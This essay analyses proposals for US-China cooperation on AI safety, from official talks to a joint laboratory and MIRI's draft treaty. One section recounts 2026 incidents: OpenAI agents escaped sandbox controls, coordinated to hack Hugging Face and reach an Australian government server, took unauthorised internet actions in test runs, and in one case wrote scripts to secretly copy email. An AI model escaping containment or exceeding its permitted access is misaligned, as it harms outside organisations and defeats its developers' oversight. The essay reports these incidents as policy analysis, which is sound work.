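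In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack, so it would hold back. The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time and can damage it without starting a war. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Schmidt also co-wrote, gives reason to doubt that rivals would notice in time, because it predicts that companies and countries may stop publishing research, hide their progress or even plant false results.

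Kissinger and Allison also reply that Washington and Moscow found common interests even before mutual assured destruction. Their own figures weaken this argument. They write that by 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation could kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. When the superpowers signed the test ban the next year, each could already do the other terrible damage.

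At Davos in January 2026, Allison still saw mutual deterrence as steadying relations between China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (2026). He also said that the international security order was at greater risk of being overturned than at any earlier point in his audience's lives. His view of deterrence suggests a more modest argument for AI talks. If nuclear weapons already deter the two countries from war, AI needs no deterrent of its own, and the urgent task is to keep AI from making nuclear forces less secure or less predictable.

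Kissinger takes a stranger approach in *Genesis*, his 2024 book with Schmidt and Mundie. They expect several superior AI systems rather than a single supreme one, and think these could check one another and keep world affairs in balance better than people can. Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* quotes their belief that only AI can successfully manage some of the risks of AI. The idea resembles the old balance of power, with machines doing some of the work of statesmen. It would require the American and Chinese governments to trust systems that Kissinger and Allison wanted them to restrain.

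When Schmidt and Allison discussed the book at Harvard in November 2024, they emphasised the need for cooperative arrangements inspired by Cold War nuclear agreements, Russia Matters reports. In June 2026, Ferguson called for a new détente based on AI arms control, although he saw little sign that Washington and Beijing were about to agree on one.

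## Later proposals, from risk talks to a joint laboratory and a treaty led by two powers

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to begin with a conversation, and later writers disagree about how much should follow it. Some want American and Chinese officials to do little more than compare safety methods. At the other extreme, researchers in California have drafted a treaty that would let the two governments stop anyone in the world from training a large AI model.

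### Talks and parallel action

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls for regular talks between senior officials, which he thinks meetings of academics and business leaders cannot replace. The talks would cover risks ranging from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to automated trading that crashes a market. He doubts that officials can simply copy nuclear arms control, because AI threats come from private groups and the systems themselves as well as from states, and because experts' forecasts of how fast the technology will advance differ by decades.

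Sheehan's similarly modest plan, "AI safety in parallel", would have each country do its own safety work and share some tests. Chinese officials, for instance, could explain how they run a national system for registering and testing models. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to believe the other's assurances, but he thinks that in a long discussion officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. He would walk away if Beijing only wanted to trade safety measures for chips, because a government won't solve hard technical problems as a half-hearted concession.

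In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) distinguish arms control, in which each side limits itself because the other does, from risk reduction, in which neither side's measures depend on the other's. Their model for risk reduction is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that each leader already favoured the policy, so the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This fits poorly with Sullivan's account, which suggests that even a commitment that requires no change in policy may need substantial bargaining. In his account, the statement took more than a year because Beijing distrusted American proposals of this kind and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere.

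MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, China's open-weight policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also reject, for now, industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks and other dangers.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) suggest that US and Chinese officials share how they look for dangers in AI but not what they find. In one kind of test, people with different levels of expertise try to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous compound in a secure laboratory, to measure whether an AI model helps them. The governments could compare their security rules and choices of substitute but keep secret the methods that got the model to help. They could also discuss filters that sit outside a model, but not safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

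The usual objection to cooperating on AI safety is that it would make Chinese AI better as well as safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises this objection and also notes that Americans discussed electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the danger depends on the area of cooperation. Knight and Singer's rule is one way to choose safer areas.

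A more serious weakness is that these proposals are all forms of dialogue and would place no duty on anyone outside the talks, so none of them would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient.

### Proposals from Chinese scholars

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, proposes a joint technical working group, designated emergency contacts in each government, and voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable.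 Xiao acknowledges that officials have the authority to respond to an AI failure, but the people who understand it mostly work for companies and universities. Both governments would therefore need better links to their own experts before emergency contacts could be of much use.

Xiao criticises Washington for seeking talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for never publishing an agenda of its own. Under the plan, Washington should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting, though export controls need not be on the agenda. Many Americans would find that condition hard to accept.

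Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, proposes taking the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the powers would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. He insists that this would not create a "G2". He is right about enforcement, since each country could refuse the principle, but Beijing and Washington would still have written the first version.

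A commentary in China-US Focus goes further, proposing that the two governments track and neutralise harmful AI agents made by private groups. If those agents ran on servers in another country, such as Brazil or Indonesia, the two governments would need that country's permission or would be policing its territory without consent.

### Bargains

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, want President Trump to negotiate an "AI deal" with Beijing. They argue that export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, because China has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power, and because ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance. They conclude that Washington should bargain while the United States is ahead.

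The United States would start by reassuring Chinese leaders that it does not intend to use AI to undermine their rule. Brundage and Werner fear that without this assurance, Beijing might neglect safety, rush to build enormous data centres or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. The assurance would give Chinese leaders more room to be cautious. The two governments could then make a bilateral arms control deal in which they agree on safeguards against catastrophic harm and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking the use of computing power. Brundage and Werner name no penalty for cheating, so each side's only remedy would be to stop complying.

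Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks China would not keep such a deal. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with AI. At the official talks in Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes this mismatch. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he credits with making Washington and Moscow serious about arms control.

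He proposes holding narrow safety talks while applying "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes in its export controls and extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then see American AI as a profound threat and accept limits on its own systems in exchange for modest limits on American ones. It would comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

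In an interview with The Wire China, the financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues, by contrast, that the same controls have failed and that the two countries should reach a safety agreement now. McGuire's reasoning also has a gap, because an American government with a two-year lead would have little reason to limit itself. The Cold War gives McGuire some support on this point, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union when it signed the test ban of 1963. But Brundage and Werner expect the pressure he recommends to push Beijing into reckless acceleration, and nobody can test beforehand which reaction is more likely.

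### A zone of trusted products

The columnist Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie, one of Kissinger's co-authors on *Genesis*, worked out a proposal for a different kind of agreement between the United States and China. In his September 2025 New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman imagines a Chinese artificial hip that uses AI to learn how its owner moves. Few Americans would let a surgeon fit one if they thought the manufacturer might misuse the data. As AI spreads into cars, power grids and household goods, he argues, such distrust could end most trade between the two countries.

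Mundie proposes putting software called a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI-enabled product. Before the product acts, the adjudicator checks the proposed action against the written law of the country concerned, whether a person ordered the action or the machine chose it. Where no law applies, it uses widely shared moral beliefs such as honesty and respect for life. Mundie and some colleagues have trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning. He told Friedman that the experiment was small but promising, though it is thin evidence for software meant to supervise every AI-enabled product in two economies.

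American and Chinese working groups would settle the technology, the legal rules and the diplomacy. Other countries could join, and those that refused could not trade or connect with the two countries' AI systems. A German carmaker, for example, would have to install the adjudicator or lose its two largest foreign markets. This goes beyond bilateral arms control because the United States and China would set terms for other countries, though those that refused could still sell elsewhere.

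Friedman anticipates the question of whose values the software would apply. He replies that neither country would adopt the other's laws, and that both already forbid theft, fraud and murder. This answer works for ordinary crime but doesn't help much with espionage or political speech, where the two governments want opposite things. An American hospital would also have to trust that nobody in China had tampered with the adjudicator. Friedman admits that the whole scheme may be impossible.

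### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two governments build the most advanced AI systems together. They first argue that the race itself is dangerous. Whoever comes second may face an enemy with complete military superiority, so a country that sees itself losing has a reason to attack before its rival finishes.

Limits like those on nuclear weapons would reduce this danger, but Goldstein and Salib think countries would give up too much by accepting them. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines and wealth it might have produced. Goldstein and Salib instead propose that the leading country always share its best model, since copying software takes little effort and leaves the owner with the original. The other country would then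 catch up at once, and neither would gain a decisive advantage by being first.

Goldstein and Salib propose merging two leading companies, for instance OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory they call "OpenSeek". They argue that a simple promise to share models would fail, because either country could hand over an inferior model and hide the better one. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory so that it could hire the best researchers and acquire the world's largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies would still dominate the other.

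Their plan has no inspectors to stop either government from running a secret second project. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory outperforming any rival, which would make a secret project pointless. But each government would already have the laboratory's newest model and researchers who knew how to make it, so a secret project could start from that model and train it further on hidden chips. Goldstein and Salib could answer that governments would have few chips left to hide after putting most of their resources into the laboratory. Each government would still have to check where the other's chips were, and dividing inference compute equally would require the same check.

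The division would also be hard for Washington to accept, because the United States has several times as much computing power as China. McGuire argues that neither country should help the other develop advanced AI, just as the superpowers never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

The joint laboratory might also have to race unless the two governments restrained its competitors. Goldstein and Salib expect it to develop AI more carefully than two racing countries would. But it would reassure the two governments only while it had the best model in the world, so it would have to stay ahead of every private company and any other project it suspected existed.

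The United States and China would make more decisions together in this laboratory than under a deal on safeguards, but they would not forbid anyone else to build AI. Other countries would have no say in running the laboratory, no guaranteed access to its model and little chance of building one as capable.

### A treaty led by two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants to stop the race altogether. In November 2025, four of its researchers published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition open to every country but run by the United States and China.

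The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would make policy by consensus, and would appoint and dismiss the director of the coalition's technical body. Each council member could veto any of that body's decisions. Other coalition members could attend the council's discussions only if the council selected them.

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetical operations it takes:

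| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit.

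To enforce these rules, the coalition would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take on unmonitored chips. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, but two years to perform 10²⁴.

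The same arithmetic explains why the treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After *n* years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

and this falls to 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in a week what now takes them two years. Governments would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, and would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other narrow uses would be exempt.

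Countries that refused to join normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They would need the coalition's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category the draft defines broadly enough to include designs more than a decade old. At first they could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but the coalition might end that later. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting the work, and every member would have to help or at least not obstruct reasonable measures. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

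Other states would gain little control by joining the treaty. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between two members, would need the council's consensus, so China could block a Dutch company's sale to Japan. The draft cites the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear inspections, as a precedent for its council, but that board has 35 members. India was able to stay outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build a bomb, whereas this treaty would not leave even non-members free to build the technology it forbids. Of the AI proposals, this treaty comes closest to a condominium, or joint rule by two powers.

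Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages as concern grows. Waiting would weaken this approach, however, because the draft mainly controls training and depends on governments acting before anyone has built a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release after the model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. As more such models are built, a treaty would also have to do more to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

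They also respond to the charge that their system would help authoritarian governments. Without a treaty, they argue, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious answer to fears about companies but a weaker one to fears about Washington and Beijing, because the council's vetoes would protect the two governments from each other without giving similar protection to Brazil or Nigeria.

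The case for other countries to accept such a treaty depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge wide disagreement but write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. At that level, many countries might accept rule by two powers as the lesser danger, but if the real chance is tiny, they would be giving up control over their own computing for very little benefit.

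### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides? | Who is bound? | Who enforces? | Did those bound consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and parallel action | Each government for itself | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody is bound |
| Tsinghua scholars' plans | Each government for itself, after talks | Nobody legally; governments that adopt a principle commit themselves politically | Nobody | Yes |
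| Brundage and Werner's AI deal | Washington and Beijing | The two governments | Each checks the other | Yes |
| McGuire's limits after pressure | Washington and Beijing, with Washington much stronger | The two governments | Mainly the United States, through the threat of reprisal | Yes, though China under pressure |
| Friedman and Mundie's trusted products | Washington and Beijing draft the rules; others may join | Makers of AI products who want access to the zone | The two governments and those that join, by refusing trade and connection | Partly; refusing would cost them two huge markets |
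| Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory | Washington and Beijing | The two governments | Nobody clearly; each relies on the laboratory staying ahead | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | At first the United States and China, each with a veto | Members, and in practice states that refuse to join | Members, with inspections, sanctions and disruption if necessary | Members yes, some perhaps under pressure; states that refuse, no |

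## Shared danger from misuse and loss of control as a ground for cooperation

Almost every proposal for the United States and China to cooperate on AI, from regular talks to MIRI's treaty, appeals to dangers the two countries share. The argument has three premises: AI endangers both countries, neither can remove the danger alone, and cooperating against it does not give the other side an advantage. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two governments to start negotiating. But a lasting agreement needs all three premises to hold, and they hold to different degrees for misuse by private groups, loss of control, and accidents between the two militaries.

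### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

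Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reconstructed the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed limited private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, and OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or services. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator still called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. OpenAI requested the inquiry and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

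The July attack is weak evidence of harm across borders because both the laboratory and its victim were American. A clearer case emerged in September. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reported that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent opened nonpublic files and wrote files of its own to an internal government server. Australia is friendly to the United States, but an American company's agent could also end up inside a Chinese government network.

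Other disclosures give more evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions than of how far the harm spreads. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and reached the real systems of outside organisations. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

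On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nobody was harmed. But Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as uncertain about the cause, and a developer can't assure a foreign government that such behaviour won't happen again if it doesn't know why it happened.

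The three companies in Cross's count are all American. Chinese agents may have behaved better, or Chinese companies may have disclosed less.

### Misuse by private groups

Criminals can download open-source AI tools and use them against a bank in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source AI program for testing network security, to automate break-ins from reconnaissance to data theft.

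A biological attack might endanger both countries even more directly, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond its target. In their essay collection, Xiao and colleagues warn that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, the Geneva policy centre that Greminger directs, says that almost no government disputes this danger. Neither work cites a case of anyone making a biological weapon with AI, so the evidence is weaker than for cybercrime.

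The claim that neither country can remove the danger alone is largely true for misuse. If American companies withheld their most dangerous models while Chinese companies published theirs, American criminals could use the Chinese ones. Each government can still reduce its own exposure by patching software faster or checking who orders synthetic DNA.

Cooperation against cybercrime could easily give a rival an advantage, because governments attack computer networks too. GCSP notes that government analysts have documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. If a model is tested for whether it can help a criminal shut down a power company, an army can learn from the results whether the model is worth using. Biological terrorism is a better subject for cooperation, since neither government wants private groups to have new pathogens. Detailed test results could still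 help someone make one, however.

### Loss of control

When a developer loses control of an AI system, the harm might be limited to the developer itself. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, AI agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure in July.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that he expected losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an attack would endanger both countries, but no known incident has come close to it.

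The United States might have prevented most of the incidents of 2026 on its own, by requiring American companies to isolate their tests properly. But Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so Chinese laboratories will probably soon be testing agents as capable as those OpenAI tested in July. Strict American rules would not protect an American hospital from an agent that escaped in Hangzhou. Rivalry with China also makes the United States less likely to adopt such rules. Greminger quotes President Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period".

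Sharing safety methods could strengthen the rival, but each country also benefits when the other controls its AI agents well. A government that believes Amodei's forecast would accept losing more of its advantage than one that expects damage from poorly controlled agents to stay within the developer's own facilities.

### Accidents between the two militaries

The case for cooperation is strongest for military accidents, because a clash between the two countries' forces would endanger both. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

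The July break-in shows how this could happen. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, so for five days the public knew about the attack but not its source. If the target had been a Chinese military network, Beijing might have suspected the American government in that time. An incident channel between the two capitals could not have cleared up the mistake until OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

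In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, though Mullin himself was 98 percent certain that the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found ordinary faults, including a router installation and a software bug. During a military crisis, a similar guess that China was responsible could do real damage before investigators found the actual cause.

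Each government can keep people in charge of its own weapons without an agreement, but it cannot stop the other from misreading an accident unless the two governments communicate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose of the new talks should be to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

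Warning a rival about an accident reveals little compared with giving a full account of how a weapon uses AI. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting what a rival learns. Its members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, with sensors of a fixed resolution. Even under a simple warning system, however, a government could falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

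### How the two countries describe the risks

A shared danger is a basis for cooperation only if both governments recognise it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. The documents included regulations, technical standards and company reports, mostly from 2023 or later. The researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed and rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

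They found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users knowing too little about the AI they deal with. The overlap was moderate on poor cybersecurity and on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or evading human control. It was weak on privacy. The two countries therefore agreed more about ordinary product faults than about the dangers that supporters of cooperation usually emphasise.

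The ratings are moderate because the two countries' concerns overlap only in part. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already learn from the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for advice on hazardous chemicals, but grouped such advice with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape oversight, but Americans wrote about this far more. Both sides worried about the theft of model weights.

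These ratings are expert judgements. Two researchers classified each case of overlap separately and settled their differences by discussion, without calculating how often they had agreed. They collected the documents in April 2024. The American side of the comparison relies heavily on the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded.

According to GCSP, Chinese institutions have since moved closer to the American approach. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the safety organisation Concordia, has published a framework that requires developers to test for extreme risks before releasing a model. The Chinese standards committee has a separate tier for systems trained with about 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold at which Biden's order required reporting. But the laboratory's framework is not a law, and the GCSP article promotes a global compact that depends on such convergence.

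Public statements by the two governments still emphasise different things. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two countries would work "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry speaking more broadly of AI that serves human civilisation and the common good. By November the two sides sounded more alike. Bessent wanted human judgement to stay in command of the technology, and Xi urged the two countries at the Shenzhen summit to keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

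### Which safety research rivals can share

American and Chinese scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. To judge which subjects are suitable for such work, they ask whether cooperation would:

- advance the most capable AI systems anywhere in the world
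- improve the rival's abilities more than one's own
- expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid
- give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software

They apply these criteria to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main risk | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner hides a way to cheat | Better |
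| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to favour its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's cyber skills | The test exposes secrets or shows how to get more from a model | Harder |

Evaluations are risky partly because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance from a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased answers reveal less about how to improve a model, but they are less relevant to the catastrophic dangers that would justify cooperation between rivals.

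Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but leave its benefits for later research, so their ranking can't show where the two countries should begin. Negotiating a common definition of an AI incident would be fairly safe, but such a definition would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. Verification research looks more useful, because any agreement with real limits would depend on it.

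### Open weights and suspected motives

The two countries can agree about misuse and still disagree about open-weight models. If the aim is, as Bessent says, to keep the most powerful models away from private groups, publishing their weights defeats it. Many Chinese experts and companies see benefits in openness. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that open-source technology could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu presented wide access to language models as a defence against harm. The shared fear of stolen weights doesn't resolve the disagreement, since anyone can download weights that a developer has published.

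Both countries might accept a narrower rule. Developers would test each model before release and withhold the weights only if the model gave substantial help with tasks such as making a pathogen. Most open models would stay available, and China would also gain protection from terrorists. But Chinese companies would have to withhold some of their best work, and each government would have to trust the other's tests.

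Each side's suspicion of the other's motives is harder to dispel. A limit on AI development in the name of safety would also preserve the American lead, and Washington announced new restrictions on AI chips days before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a threat to the détente. Chinese officials have reason to ask whether safety talks serve the same purpose as the chip controls, and Americans can ask whether Xi wants coordination because China is behind.

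A government's demands on its own companies are one test of whether it is sincere about AI safety. California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI over an alleged lack of safety measures, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. These lawsuits hurt a leading American company and do nothing to slow China, so American concern about safety cannot be only a pretext. But the states do not conduct foreign policy, and the federal government still relies mainly on voluntary review. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

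The two governments have talked despite their mutual suspicion. China's account of the Shenzhen summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, even as its commerce ministry threatened to retaliate for the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The promise is too vague to require concessions from either side.

### Who pays, and who else should take part

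Two countries can face the same danger and still disagree over who should bear the burden of reducing it. Suppose a safety rule would save each of them losses worth 10 units, but would impose a burden of 4 units on the United States and 12 on China. Together they would save 20 units and bear a burden of 16, so the rule is worthwhile overall. But China would be 2 units worse off and would refuse. The United States would be 6 units better off, so it could offer China between 2 and 6 units in compensation, perhaps by relaxing some export controls.

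Real rules burden the two countries just as unevenly. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would mainly affect Chinese companies. An equal limit on computing power would make American companies give up more, since they have more of it, while a freeze on further development would leave China permanently behind. Combining several rules could spread the burden, but it would make the negotiations longer and more complicated. Measures such as accident warnings avoid most of this problem because neither country has to give up much.

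The danger from private groups also raises doubts about an agreement between only two countries. Criminals can work from anywhere, rent computing power in one country and attack another. The best argument for starting with two is that the United States and China could restrict the most dangerous models at the source, before anyone abroad obtained them. This would be bilateral arms control if they limited only their own companies, but they would be moving towards a condominium if they tried to force Indonesia or Brazil to act against groups on its territory.

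The United States and China don't need to go that far to pursue criminals together. Bucknall and colleagues mention US-Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, and Greminger points to the recent UN convention against cybercrime as a sign that many governments can still agree on crime. Countries harmed by accidents also have reason to be included. Australia's government, which found an American company's AI agent on its server, has as good a claim to a prompt warning as China's does.

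## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, 2023-2026

By late November 2026, the only specific rule about AI that the American and Chinese governments had both affirmed in writing was that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. They had also promised several times to hold talks and agreed in principle to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Nothing they had published limited which models either country could build.

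### From San Francisco to Busan

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended without a joint statement. American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander think the meeting stalled partly because of who attended, and they advise both governments to send senior officials and technical experts.

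The statement on nuclear weapons came from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. A president could therefore make the final decision in a few minutes, relying almost entirely on a machine's advice. Biden and Xi also called for prudence in developing military AI, but didn't define "prudence".

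After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years, which Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was developing. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation. The White House's list of results covered trade and drugs but not AI.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

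During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China announced the agreement first, through foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the plan in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent's stated aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

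Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent was to lead the American delegation. Choosing a finance minister tied AI closely to trade. The two countries' teams discussed AI during economic consultations just before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

On 24 September Trump lowered expectations, saying that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi took a slightly different position in the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), telling Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

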